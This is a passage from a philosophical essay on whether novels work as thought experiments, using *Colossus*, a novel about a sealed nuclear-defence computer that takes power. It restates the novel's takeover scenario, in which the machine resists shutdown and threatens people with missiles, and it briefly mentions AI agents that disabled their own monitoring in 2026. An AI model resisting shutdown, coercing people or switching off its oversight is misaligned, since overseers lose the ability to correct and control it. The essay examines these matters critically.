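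Elgin agrees with the philosopher Michael Strevens that a falsehood does no harm if what it gets wrong makes no difference to the behaviour in question, and she adds that it can also help. The Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations, describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Because it leaves out how any particular species breeds, it applies to cheetahs and gazelles, to starfish and molluscs, and even to predatory lenders and their borrowers. Someone with a complete account of each pair might never notice that the pairs had anything in common.

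Whether a falsehood is harmless also depends on what people want to know. An economist can treat car buyers as perfectly rational, because their quirks cancel out in the total sales, but a psychologist can't do so when studying why teenage boys like flashy cars. People can also misread a good model. Textbook diagrams usually draw the earth's orbit as a long oval to show that it is an ellipse, and a student who takes the drawing literally will be badly wrong, because the orbit is almost a circle.

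Le Bihan (2019) argues in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* that such falsehoods have instrumental value. Whether Le Bihan is right matters little for a reader of *Colossus*, because the false story has to lead to something true about real systems either way.

### The pattern in *Colossus*

*Colossus* most clearly exemplifies the pattern of an irreversible handover of control. The government gives a machine power and gives up every means of taking it back, and only then discovers that it has misjudged the machine.

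Many of the novel's falsehoods make no difference to this pattern. There is no United States of North America, and no computer of 1966 could have held Colossus's side of the conversation. The perfect seal does make a difference, because if the builders of real systems always keep some way in, the novel is wrong about something the pattern depends on. The novel also implies that a machine that enemies cannot get into must shut out its makers too, but a bank vault keeps out thieves and lets in the staff, who have the combination. Someone might steal the combination, so there is a real trade-off between security and control, though it is much less stark than the one Jones describes.

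Scientists can test a result by keeping the exemplified feature fixed and varying everything else. Elgin thinks people test a work of art similarly, by looking for the feature outside it. The irreversible handover is easy to find elsewhere. In 1935, scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the sugar crop. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia, and nobody has been able to get rid of them. Unlike Colossus, the toads did not bargain or make threats, so Colossus's personality seems inessential to the pattern.

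A reader who is worried about AI still has to find out whether any AI system shares the pattern, which means knowing who can switch the system off and what else would stop working if they did. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 do not qualify, because both companies could still stop their models. A hospital might come closer if it let a computer schedule all its operations and, over the years, lost the staff who could do it by hand. It could still switch the computer off, but it would then have no way to schedule operations. Elgin thinks extreme fictions are useful because they prepare people for milder cases like this. Captain Ahab's obsession in *Moby-Dick* is very rare, but a reader who has seen it determine a ship's course may recognise a weaker form in someone they know.

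Readers who look for a fiction's pattern in real life may not find it. The clear line between good and evil in cowboy films does not extend to life outside them, and Elgin says that people who realise this learn something about the films' simplifying assumptions. But readers who don't check whether the pattern holds in real life can be badly mistaken. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* discusses a well-known imaginary case in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a ticking bomb. Many people conclude from it that torture is permissible in principle. In real cases torture probably would not work, and people who consider an accurate case no longer judge it permissible.

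### A hypothesis, but not a likelihood

A swatch shows a customer what a tweed is like but not how much of it is in the warehouse. Similarly, *Colossus* can show what a rogue AI might be like but not how likely one is. Elgin accepts that nobody can infer from Ahab that such an obsession exists. A computer simulation of metals at absolute zero can likewise show that their electrical resistance would disappear, without showing that any metal ever gets that cold.

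Elgin is less careful about Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Nora is a pampered and stifled middle-class wife. When Betty Friedan described the same predicament in *The Feminine Mystique*, more than eighty years after the play, critics doubted that it was as painful as she said. Elgin says that Ibsen had already answered them. Perhaps he had, if they doubted only that such a marriage *could* be so painful. Showing that many wives found it so would take evidence about actual wives, such as the answers Friedan had collected from her former classmates.

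The novel can provide a hypothesis to check, for instance that the systems best protected against outsiders will also be the hardest for their owners to correct. Engineers could test this by comparing real systems, and the bank vault suggests that it may often be false. In *Thought Experiments Repositioned*, Levy (2024) treats exemplifying and helping with discovery as uncontroversial uses of thought experiments, and justifying philosophical claims as a more controversial one. A large part of the appeal of Elgin's account is that it needs only the uncontroversial uses.

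Even so, Elgin sets a fairly high standard for understanding. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she describes it as a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw new conclusions. A reader who finishes *Colossus* and investigates no further may understand the scenario very well, but they do not yet understand real defence computers any better, because they have not connected the pattern to any facts about those computers.

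### How a machine that does not exist can display anything

By Elgin's definition, a thing can exemplify only features it has. A swatch can show what tweed is like because it is tweed. Colossus does not exist, so it seems to have no features to exemplify. The novel exists, but it consists of words and does not control missiles, so it cannot exemplify controlling them.

Her first answer is that a thing can have a feature metaphorically. The computer that simulates a metal at absolute zero is warm, yet physicists can usefully describe the events in the simulation as happening at absolute zero. In the same way, *A Doll's House* can exemplify discontent, although a play has no feelings.

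Elgin also points out that "a picture of a hippogriff" can mean a picture that portrays a hippogriff, which is impossible because there are none, or a picture of a certain kind, which people learn to recognise just as they recognise a landscape without knowing the place. She puts maps of Mordor and descriptions of ideal gases in the same category. People can use such pictures and descriptions to represent things that do exist. Joshua Reynolds painted the actress Sarah Siddons as the tragic muse, and physicists represent an ordinary spring as a perfect oscillator, though neither the muse nor the perfect oscillator exists. A reader can likewise think of a real computer *as* a Colossus and see whether this brings out anything important about it.

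These answers explain how a story about an imaginary machine can be about real ones. But a story still differs from a swatch or an experiment, because Colossus has only the features that Jones gave it and whatever follows from them. A piece of tweed hangs the way tweed does even if the weaver doesn't know how tweed hangs, so a customer can learn something from it that the weaver never noticed. Similarly, Michelson and Morley got a result from their experiment that they had thought inconceivable.

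That is enough for the irreversible handover, because nobody can take back a power after giving up every means of recovering it. This claim is close to a tautology, but that matters less to Elgin than to Norton, because a sample doesn't have to state anything. The sample helps people recognise further cases, which they can miss even when they would never deny the general claim.

Colossus's wish for a link to Guardian and its skill at catching saboteurs do not follow from the handover, so Jones had to supply them. Elgin says nobody should trust a simulation's output if the programmer left out something that affects the result or gave it the wrong weight. Nobody in 1966 knew what affects the aims of a capable machine, so a reader should not take those parts of the novel as a sample of anything real.

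### Whether people read novels in this way

McComb (2020), in *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning*, has a different worry about Elgin's argument. By treating novels as thought experiments, Elgin may explain how people learn from something that only looks like literature, and miss how they learn from novels as they ordinarily read them. McComb points to three differences. Thought experiments are simple enough to take in at once, while novels are often hard even to summarise. A well-known thought experiment comes with a conclusion, while readers can interpret a novel as they like. And readers of novels enjoy what they imagine for its own sake.

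McComb's example comes from Dostoevsky's *Demons*. Kirillov, who has a theory about suicide, asks the narrator to imagine a stone the size of a house hanging over his head, and whether it would hurt if it fell. The narrator says it would not, and Kirillov replies that anyone who actually stood under it would still be very afraid of the pain. Someone who treats this as a thought experiment uses the dread only to reach a conclusion, while an ordinary reader also wants to feel it as part of enjoying the book.

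Elgin partly answers the objection that readers are free to interpret a novel in different ways. She holds that a symbol can have several correct interpretations, and that this is true of experiments as well as novels, as the history of the Michelson–Morley experiment shows. She thinks Shakespeare's *Henry V* exemplifies both a favourable and an unfavourable attitude to war. But having several correct interpretations makes a novel harder to use as evidence. People know from the customs of the trade to look at the colour of a paint sample and ignore the card, but readers have no such custom for deciding whether *Colossus* is a sample of irreversible handovers, of arms races or of official vanity.

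McComb's other points are weaker objections here. Someone who asks what *Colossus* is evidence for is no longer reading purely for pleasure, and can use the pattern even if most readers never do. If McComb is right, though, it would be a mistake to assume that all the novel's readers have learned about irreversible handovers, since most may simply have enjoyed the story.

### Learning to apply a theory, and changing perspective

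Michael Stuart also connects thought experiments with understanding. As *A Game of Perspectives* (Binini, Huemer and Molinari, 2024) summarises his view, thought experiments mainly help people grasp what a theory amounts to and develop new skills, rather than supply new knowledge. For example, an engineer might follow every step of the off-switch calculation but never have asked what counts as the switch in a real project. It might be a button, a contract, or one employee who knows the password. Working out who in *Colossus* could have stopped the machine, and up to what point, is practice for asking this at work.

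In *Epistemology of Experimental Imagination*, Stuart adds that thought experiments are open-ended and so demand a mental effort that examples do not. He calls them "more than mere arguments, but less than fully worked-out fictions". This suggests that a novel could be worse practice for the reader than a short scenario, since Jones has already decided what happens at every stage. To get the same practice from the novel, a reader would have to change the story and work out the consequences.

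Binini and colleagues propose that thought experiments also express a perspective, a point of view from which some things stand out and others go unnoticed. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that fiction is a game of make-believe with shared rules, like a children's game in which a stick counts as a sword. They think scientists often break these rules, whereas others who apply Walton's idea to science tend to assume that everyone follows them. Scientists fill the gaps in a rival's scenario with details the rival did not want, or they change the set-up, and each side then has to examine the other's point of view. On this reading, Galileo's dialogue shows how people with different theories imagine the same case differently, and invites readers to try both ways.

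In *Colossus*, the President's officials see the seal as a protection, and Forbin later finds it an obstacle. A reader who has taken both points of view may then look at a real security measure from the side of the people who will have to repair it. But people can adopt a mistaken perspective as vividly as a sound one. Binini and colleagues suggest judging a perspective partly by how many relevant truths it helps people notice, and here someone would have to establish those truths by studying real machines.

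In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin (2025) similarly argues that whether people should accept a commitment in any inquiry depends largely on whether it gives them resources for learning more. By that standard, *Colossus* is worth keeping in mind if it leads engineers and officials to ask better questions, even though nothing in it happened. It could also lead them to ask the wrong ones, because a sample draws attention to some features at the expense of others. The OpenAI agents that switched off their own monitoring in 2026 were doing routine software work, so someone who had learned from Jones to watch for sealed weapons computers would have had no particular reason to check them.

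## Whether a novel's length and detail help or spoil the experiment

Galileo's argument about the stones takes a page or two, while *Colossus* is a full-length novel. Elgin doesn't think this difference matters much. But a novel's extra pages contain characters, scenery and suspense, and philosophers disagree about whether these help or hinder readers in judging the case.

### Three claims about novels and thought experiments

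People who compare novels to thought experiments may be making any of three claims, which the philosopher David Egan distinguished in 2016 and Borstner and Todorović summarise. The applicability claim is that people can use novels as material for thought experiments. The identity claim is that novels are thought experiments. The cognitivism claim is that novels give knowledge because they are so like thought experiments. Egan accepts the first claim and rejects the other two.

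The applicability claim is hard to dispute. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a man, Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Jackson compared him to the hero of H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind", a sighted man who cannot convince a blind people that he has an extra sense. Jackson could use the story in an argument about colour vision even though Wells was not making one.

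Egan rejects the other two claims because people treat thought experiments and novels differently. They use a thought experiment to make an argument, and they read it as a strict allegory in which every concrete element stands for something abstract. In Thomson's case, the violinist stands for the fetus. In a novel, readers find meaning in how the concrete details relate to one another. Forbin's love affair stands for nothing in an argument about missiles, but it matters in the book because the designer of the world's most powerful machine has to fake it to get a message out.

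People also criticise novels and thought experiments by different standards. Huemer, in *Power and Limits of a Picture*, points out that a thought experiment can be wrong, whereas a critic who finds a novel superficial or biased doesn't usually call it incorrect. This difference is less clear for *Colossus*. SFFWorld's reviewer found the characters too trusting, which is a flaw in the story but also a reason to doubt one of the premises a reader would have to accept to learn from it.

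The identity claim depends partly on definitions. Miščević groups literary fictions with thought experiments in a broader class of things people act out in imagination, but denies that the fictions are thought experiments proper. Davies replies that some of them are, by Miščević's own definition. Even if Davies is right, the cognitivism claim does not follow, because a novel could be a bad thought experiment.

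### Novels as badly controlled experiments

A confounding factor is something other than the factor under study that affects an experiment's result. A chemist who wants to know whether heat speeds up a reaction keeps the concentrations fixed, because changing them could also affect the speed. Borstner and Todorović agree with Elgin that laboratory experiments and thought experiments both work by removing confounding factors, but they think novels reintroduce them. They would compare a novel to nature, where many influences act at once, and a thought experiment to the result of isolating one part of nature.

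The result of a thought experiment is the reader's verdict, so anything that sways the verdict without bearing on the question is a confounding factor. Psychologists have found such factors even in cases a few sentences long. People's judgements about sacrificing someone for the greater good, for example, vary with that person's nationality. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) describes an experiment in which philosophers judged three ways of killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley: diverting it with a switch, dropping the person in front of it with a lever, and pushing them. Those who read about dropping or pushing first were more likely to judge the cases equivalent than those who read about the switch first. If the order of three short cases can sway trained philosophers' judgements, a novel full of victims, nationalities and motives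 has many more ways to sway its readers. Borstner and Todorović think that experiments on readers of fiction confirm this.

Borstner and Todorović illustrate the problem with two works by Ursula K. Le Guin. "The Matter of Seggri" describes a planet with sixteen women for every man. The women work and study, while the men live in castles and compete in games. The winners go to houses where women pay them for sex. When a visitor asks why a clever man can't go to college, a woman explains that learning makes men's muscles flabby and leaves them impotent. After men win the right to leave the castles, the managers of a pottery refuse to hire them because their hormones would make them unreliable. Readers recognise excuses that men have made for excluding women. Borstner and Todorović think that this lesson is correct but that readers reach it partly through sympathy for a man who suffers rape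 and betrayal, which has no bearing on whether the excuses are good. Their shortened version keeps only the imbalance of the sexes, the exclusion of men and the women's reasons. To this, Borstner and Todorović add that the reasons are obviously mistaken, and ask why people accepted the same ones for excluding women.

"Vegempathy" is a satire in which Le Guin proposes that people live on oxygen alone, since plants may suffer too. She describes vegetables torn from the earth and chewed while still alive. Borstner and Todorović reduce this to the question of whether, if plants could feel as much as animals, it would be futile to stop killing animals for food because people would still be killing plants. The mistake is easy to find in this form. Farm animals eat far more plants than people would need if they ate the plants themselves, so giving up meat would spare plants as well. Borstner and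 Todorović also notice that Le Guin uses no such language about cows, and suggests only that a cow with a full udder might be relieved to be milked.

"Vegempathy" is a good example of loaded language hiding a gap in an argument, but it is only about three pages long, so it is little help in judging the effect of length. "The Matter of Seggri" is a less convincing example. Le Guin leaves readers to notice that the women's reasons are bad, while the shortened version states this outright, and telling readers that something is obvious can also sway them.

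Gregory Currie goes further in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). In a passage that Borstner and Todorović quote, he doubts that fictions have even the "modest reliability" of thought experiments in science and philosophy, because most fictions lack the features that make good thought experiments reliable. In *Book Symposium*, Currie presents this doubt as part of the book's argument that people often exaggerate how much fiction can teach. Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, takes Currie's main reason to be that nobody tests novels by peer review, experiment and argument. Boyd replies that science aims at bold discoveries, which often overturn what seemed secure and may later be overturned themselves. This fairly describes how scientists find ideas, but a bold idea still needs those tests before anyone should rely on it. A short case is also much easier to test than a novel. Bohr could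 answer Einstein by working out what happens when someone weighs the same box of light, but nobody is likely to rewrite all of *Colossus* with one change to see whether the ending still follows.

### Accidents in the plot

Novelists and playwrights also have artistic reasons to choose unlikely events. Huemer's example is Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*. A physicist called Möbius has made discoveries that could lead to terrible weapons, so he hides in a sanatorium and pretends to be mad. Two other patients are secret agents who are also pretending to be mad and have come for his work. Möbius persuades them that all three should stay for the sake of humanity. Then they learn that the sanatorium's director copied his papers long ago and is using them to take over the world.

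Dürrenmatt's play resembles a controlled experiment in having few characters and one small setting, and he attached a list of theses to it. One thesis, however, is that a story is finished only when it has taken "its worst possible turn", which he says happens by accident. Huemer concludes that if the play were a thought experiment, it would be a badly conducted one. He still thinks it is valuable, because its bizarre events draw the audience into thinking about real problems. Events in *Colossus* also keep taking the worse turn. A longer plot gives the author more choices, and Jones chose disaster at most of them.

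*Two cultures but one epistemology* defends this freedom. It argues that the set-up of a thought experiment determines its conclusion, while the opening of a novel leaves the rest undecided, and that the novelist discovers what happens by imagining how the characters interact, much as a scientist runs an experiment. In *Crime and Punishment*, for example, Raskolnikov confesses to Sonya that he is a murderer, and she embraces him and promises never to leave him. Readers who doubt that anyone would do this can look for similar behaviour in other books and in life, as scientists try to repeat a surprising result.

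This comparison makes the novelist's knowledge very important. When he imagined Sonya, Dostoevsky could draw on the many people he had known, but Jones had no experience of machines like Colossus.

### What the extra detail can add

De Smedt and De Cruz think philosophers' cases are too bare. They cite research finding that people are inventive but vague when they imagine the distant future, and detailed but unadventurous when they imagine the near future. Science fiction can be both inventive and detailed. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers travel so fast that centuries pass on Earth during tours that last them a few months. Each time they come home, the medicine, sexual customs and language are stranger, and so are the food prices, which few readers of a one-line case about time slowing down would think about.

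They also argue that people sometimes have to be emotionally involved to appreciate what a decision means. In an episode of the TV series *Battlestar Galactica*, the last human beings are fleeing by spaceship. Their leaders destroy a passenger liner that the enemy seems to be tracking, although 1,345 people may still be aboard. The pursuit ends, and 47,973 people survive. By numbers alone this is an easier decision than the trolley case, but the leaders still feel guilty, and the president keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher and science fiction writer whom De Cruz interviewed, thinks people should sometimes judge moral questions with this kind of involvement and sometimes more coldly.

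A third advantage they see is that readers of fiction don't have to reach a verdict. A philosophy paper needs a conclusion, but a reader of Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* can go along with a society that has no laws without having to accept or reject its politics. De Smedt and De Cruz also draw the opposite lesson from the trolley experiments. They argue that if context changes people's judgements, philosophers should add context and compare the bare case with the detailed one. This is a good suggestion, because a reader who reaches different verdicts can then look for the detail responsible and ask whether it ought to matter.

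Heinlein's novel also shows the limits of detail. A long story about a society without laws has to explain what happens to murderers, which a short case could ignore. In the novel, the victim's friends kill the murderer, and one of the characters reports that this causes no problems. De Smedt and De Cruz say that the novel presents in detail how an anarchist society could function. But it functions because Heinlein decided that it would, and having to address murder didn't stop him from choosing a convenient answer.

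### Writing a plot as building an argument

Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues that writing a story is a way of constructing an argument. The characters' desires and goals are the premises, and each action has to follow from them. The antagonists argue for a contrary conclusion, and the ending settles which side wins. Stories and papers can fail in the same ways. A philosopher shouldn't introduce a new theory at the last moment to solve a problem, just as a novelist shouldn't introduce a new character to do so. Tolkien sends Gandalf along from the start instead of introducing him when somebody has to fight the Balrog.

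Uckelman thinks the main difference is that a story's starting points need no justification. A philosopher has to defend each assumption, and then whatever the defence assumes, and may take a long time to reach the interesting part. A novelist can begin with faster-than-light travel, but still has to give the starting points some motivation and make the story believable, which nobody requires of an elaborate trolley case.

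Uckelman denies that this makes fiction the same as thought experiment, partly because a thought experiment has a narrower aim. She cites a model by the philosopher Sören Häggqvist, in which T is the theory under test, C is the scenario, and W is something that should be true in the scenario if the theory is right. The symbol ◊ means "possibly", and A □→ B means that if A were the case, B would be:

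1. ◊C (the scenario is possible)
2. T ⊃ (C □→ W) (if the theory is true, W would hold in the scenario)
3. C □→ ¬W (in fact W would not hold in it)
4. Therefore ¬T (the theory is false)

Uckelman objects that novelists are not usually trying to refute a theory. But *Colossus* fits the model fairly well if T is the President's belief that a machine without emotions must be safe, and W is that the machine never threatens the people it protects. The model also shows how extra detail affects the argument. If C includes only the handover and the seal, line 3 is doubtful, because the machine might behave well. If C includes everything Colossus does, line 3 is true by stipulation, but line 1 becomes a stronger claim, because all those events have to be possible together.

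Uckelman argues that we can trust some conclusions drawn from premises nobody has justified, because human nature stays the same in an invented world and what a writer learns there about people's reactions carries over to the real one. But we can't use human nature to predict how Jones's machine would behave. Uckelman also compares stories to the diagrams that mathematicians draw while looking for a proof and leave out when they publish it. If this comparison is right, the story helps someone find an argument, and the argument justifies the conclusion, as Norton would say. The story helps the writer most, because the writer has to work out what each character would do next.

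### How far the reader can test the story

Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, considers science fiction, utopias and dystopias the novels most usefully compared to thought experiments. A thought experiment describes something nobody has carried out, and so does *Brave New World*, whereas realist novelists tried to describe their own society accurately. Huxley and Orwell also exaggerated to get readers to judge a political system.

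Vidmar follows Davies in distinguishing several kinds of things readers can learn from fiction. To learn facts, or what an experience feels like, readers need a reliable author or some familiarity with the subject. To learn general principles, Davies thinks they draw on their unspoken knowledge, so the learning depends on "reliability in the reader". But science fiction resembles a thought experiment because it departs from anything that has happened, and the further it departs, the less readers know that they could test it against.

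Vidmar also thinks novels are worth reading even if they supply only hypotheses. Novels can contradict one another, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Planter's Northern Bride* did over slavery, so readers have to weigh what they find. Following the philosopher Peter Kivy, she argues that they do much of this between sittings and after they finish. Length is an advantage here because it gives readers more time to think. Someone who takes a week to read *Colossus* has several evenings to wonder why nobody cuts off the computer's power, while someone who reads a one-paragraph case will probably answer at once.

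Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, is more sceptical. If readers judge a story by knowledge they use in ordinary life, they could apply that knowledge directly, without the story. (They might not think to do so, as King David did not until he heard about the lamb.) If the story adds something else, it may be something that doesn't belong in an argument. Dohrn takes an example from the philosopher David Velleman, in which a statue of a ruler falls on the man who usurped his throne. The audience feels that the usurper has been punished, although his crime did not make the statue fall. Similarly, in *Colossus*, an overconfident President ignores a warning and disaster follows. Readers may feel that the story had to end this way because so many stories about pride do.

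### *Colossus* in under a hundred words

Borstner and Todorović consider extraction as a remedy, which means rewriting a novel's central case as a short thought experiment without the plot, characters and emotive language. For *Colossus*, the result might be:

> A state gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, with orders to defend the country. Its engineers seal the computer so that no enemy can interfere, and afterwards nobody, including the engineers, can alter it or switch it off. Later the computer begins to pursue an aim the government opposes. The government tells it to stop, but it continues, and it is willing to use the missiles against anyone who obstructs it. Can the state regain control? If not, which of its earlier decisions would have had to be different?

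The thought experiment ends with questions so that readers have to work out the outcome, which Jones chose in the novel. Some of the details it leaves out were weak evidence, some were decoration, and some were useful constraints because they made Jones deal with consequences that a shorter text could have skipped.

| Left out | What it was |
|---|---|
| Officials overrule a worried designer and take fright too late | Weak evidence, since readers know something about how officials behave |
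| The Soviet Union has a machine of its own | Constraint: a state that arms itself has rivals, and Jones had to say what they would do |
| Forbin tries to disarm the warheads | Constraint: it answers the obvious question of why nobody does |
| The attempt fails | Decoration, since Jones could have let it succeed |
| The sham love affair | Mostly decoration, though it explains how people might plot against a machine that watches them |
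| The President's looks and temper | Decoration that turns readers against his opinion |
| The destruction of Los Angeles | Decoration, since anyone with missiles can destroy a city |
| Colossus tells Forbin that he will love it | Decoration that makes the machine seem human |

The best argument for length is that it constrains the plot. A long plot that stays coherent gives some support to the claim that its events are possible, because each new event could have exposed a contradiction. The support is small because a novelist can avoid a difficulty without solving it.

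A short thought experiment extracted from the novel can also keep its constraints. Two more sentences could add the rival machine and the warheads without bringing back the love affair. But someone who had never read the novel might not have thought to include those constraints.

Brevity has a drawback too. Dohrn discusses a case in which someone looks at a clock at 8:28 and correctly believes that it is 8:28, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. Most philosophers say that this person doesn't know the time. Yet the description doesn't rule out that the person knew when the clock had stopped and could work out the time from that. Readers ignore this possibility because they fill the gaps with what is normal. But they don't know what is normal for a sealed defence computer, so one reader of the extraction may imagine a faulty program and another a scheming mind. Jones's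 details at least give every reader roughly the same machine to think about.

### Whether extraction requires knowing the lesson already

An anonymous reviewer of Borstner and Todorović's article objected to extraction on the grounds that a reader has to know which details are relevant before deciding which to drop, and a reader who knows that has already understood the story's lesson and doesn't need the short version. Borstner and Todorović take this seriously, and add that people will tend to extract whatever confirms their existing beliefs. They also cite a dilemma that the philosopher S. Gartner poses for thought experiments in ethics. If the author gives few details, any further detail might change the verdict, but if the author gives many, readers can only confirm the author's view and not test it.

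But people can often tell what a question depends on without knowing the answer. A chemist knows to control the temperature before finding out how the reaction will go. Similarly, a reader can see that the seal is relevant to regaining control and that the President's weight is not, and still have to work out whether the state could regain it. This reply is weaker for the extraction's last question, about which decision should have been different, because a version that mentions the seal and leaves out the rival machine already favours one answer.

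Readers can reduce this problem by comparing several versions. For example, a reader whose verdict changes in a version where the President is tall and patient has discovered a bias. But to judge which changes should matter, readers need to know something about machines and governments that they can't learn from the novel.

The objection also leaves out the order in which people learn things. A reader may not realise that the seal keeps out the makers until they see Forbin try to get back in. By the time this reader could write the extraction, they would already have learned the lesson from the novel. Writing the extraction is still useful because other people can check it, just as they can check a proof that a mathematician writes out after seeing why a theorem is true.

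It is harder to stop people from extracting only what they already believe. The best protection is probably to ask people who disagree to write their own versions, since one work can yield incompatible thought experiments, as Borstner and Todorović accept. A reader who sympathised with Colossus might write that a computer takes the world's nuclear weapons away from governments that were ready to use them and sets about improving human life, and then ask whether people should try to get the weapons back. The version above leaves out this side of the novel.

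## Dennett's warnings about stories that produce strong intuitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intuition pump" for a story that produces a strong intuition, and he thought people should be suspicious of the certainty they feel afterward. Someone who cuts *Colossus* down to a hundred words, for example, may still feel certain that the state could never get its missiles back. Dennett tested such stories by changing their details to see whether the intuition changed too. The same test can show which of Jones's choices the disaster in *Colossus* depends on.

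### The Chinese room and the first intuition pump

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticise a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and hands back the result. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

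Dennett (1980) answered in *The milk of human intentionality* that an intuition pump is usually "a persuader or pedagogical tool", good for getting other people to see something one already believes. He said he loved to use them himself, but that Searle's Chinese room relied on "ill-gotten gains". Readers picture a man with a few sheets of paper and find it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. But a program that could keep up a conversation would be enormously complicated, and the man is only one small part of the system that runs it. Once readers think about what the whole system has to do, it is no longer obvious that it understands nothing. Dennett claimed only that Searle had not shown such understanding to be impossible, not that the system does understand.

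The following year Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I*, with a commentary. Hofstadter suggested treating an intuition pump as a device with many settings and turning all the knobs. They found at least five knobs on the Chinese room: what the system consists of, how accurate the computation is, how big the system is, who is inside, and how fast that person works. Different settings produced different verdicts. They argued that people should mistrust a verdict that depends on an oversimplification. Searle replied angrily that Hofstadter had written "a few slips" of paper where Searle had written "bits". Dennett thought this proved the point, because people should be wary of a thought experiment that fails when one of those words replaces the other.

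Dennett returned to intuition pumps in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, where he complained that they are "often abused, though seldom deliberately" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers had made the laws of nature sound frightening by comparing them to a surgeon who secretly controls a person's choices through wires in the brain. Dennett answered that the surgeon is frightening because he has plans of his own, which the laws of nature do not. Much of the dread in *Colossus* also comes from the machine having plans.

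Some readers took "intuition pump" for an insult. In *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (Brockman 1996), Dennett admits that he first used the term derogatorily, but he also calls intuition pumps the real legacy of philosophy. Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon have many flaws as arguments, yet people have organised their thinking around them for centuries. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he says that some intuition pumps are excellent, some dubious and only a few deceptive. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* points out that Dennett had changed his mind. In 1980 he treated them mainly as ways to persuade, but by 2013 he thought they could also help people find things out.

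Dennett's own *Where Am I?* (Dennett 1978) is such a story. The Pentagon recruits a narrator called Dennett for a dangerous mission involving a buried nuclear warhead. Because its radiation harms only brains, surgeons leave his in a vat in Texas and connect it to his body by radio. He looks at his brain through the glass and can't make himself believe that he is in the vat. Later he loses the body underground and then seems to be in the vat, and later still he acquires a new body and a computer copy of his brain. Each change upsets the reader's answer to the question of where the narrator is. The short story varies its scenario several times, whereas Jones's novel follows one version to the end.

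### Mary and the blue banana

*Thought experiment 9* (Edmonds, 2025) describes Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has grown up alone in a black-and-white room, where even her food is black and white. She has read everything there is to know about colour, from wavelengths to the nerves in the retina. Then she sees a red tomato for the first time. Most people think she learns what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

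Dennett retells the Mary story with a different ending. To trick her, her captors make a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She astonishes them by saying at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She can tell because she already knows everything about how colours affect the nervous system, including exactly how blue and yellow things would make her react.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that readers resist this ending more than Jackson's. Dennett thinks this is because they have not imagined Mary's complete physical knowledge. In a passage quoted by Johann (2010), he says that such knowledge is so "preposterously immense" that nobody even tries to picture it. People instead imagine someone who knows a great deal but less than Mary, perhaps as much as today's scientists put together. That person would learn something from seeing a tomato.

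Mary might identify the blue banana's colour by noticing her own reactions and still learn for the first time what blue looks like, so Dennett's example doesn't prove that she learns nothing. But if readers can't tell what complete knowledge would let her do, their confidence in Jackson's ending is poor evidence that he is right.

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine is more favourable to Jackson. It calls the story a loaded but useful question, because physicalists, who think the physical facts are all the facts, have to explain why Mary seems to learn something. It doesn't matter that nobody could grow up without seeing the colour of a bruise or of her own blood, because Mary only stands for a body of knowledge. The article's test for an unrealistic case is whether people can learn anything from the answer about situations they are actually in.

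Dennett argues that readers of both stories skip over complexity that might change their answer. They overlook the program in Searle's story and most of what Mary knows in Jackson's. Readers of *Colossus* may similarly overlook what it takes to have "sole control" of a missile force, which needs electricity, spare parts and many technicians. Crews still service the warheads in the novel, since Forbin uses their work as cover for the sabotage, so Colossus depends on the people it threatens. This may not save them, because Colossus could threaten to destroy a city unless they came to work, but a reader who has never thought about it isn't justified in feeling certain.

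### Missing background and the proper place of intuitions

Kathleen Wilkes, who wanted to rule out stories that treat computers as persons, had a related complaint that fantastic cases leave out the background people need to judge them. If people split in two like amoebas, for example, we would need to know whether it happened once in a lifetime or every spring, whether they could prevent it, and which half would own the house. Wilkes thought we would not know what to say about such people. Physicists can usually work out which missing details matter, but she suspected that for a concept like "person" there may be no answer even in principle.

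The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that thin description is a problem, but treats it as a fault in particular thought experiments. A thought experiment improves as its author adds relevant detail. By that standard *Colossus* is uneven, because readers learn a lot about the officials but much less about how the machine got its aims.

Dennett was also wary of fantastic cases. He imagined a cow giving birth to something identical, atom for atom, to a shark. If asked whether the animal was a shark, he thought, a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. As a rule of thumb, he held that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. No state has put a sealed computer in charge of its missiles, as happens in *Colossus*, but computers can now hold conversations, so by Dennett's rule the novel is more useful in that respect than when it was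 published.

Dennett and others also suspected that intuition pumps rely on everyday concepts that science may overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Galileo's closed cabin on a moving ship as a counterexample. Galileo used only everyday concepts, such as tossing a ball and watching birds fly, and physicists still accept the principle he drew from them. But people have plenty of experience tossing balls, and Dennett's suspicion seems fairer when a thought experiment describes something they have never experienced.

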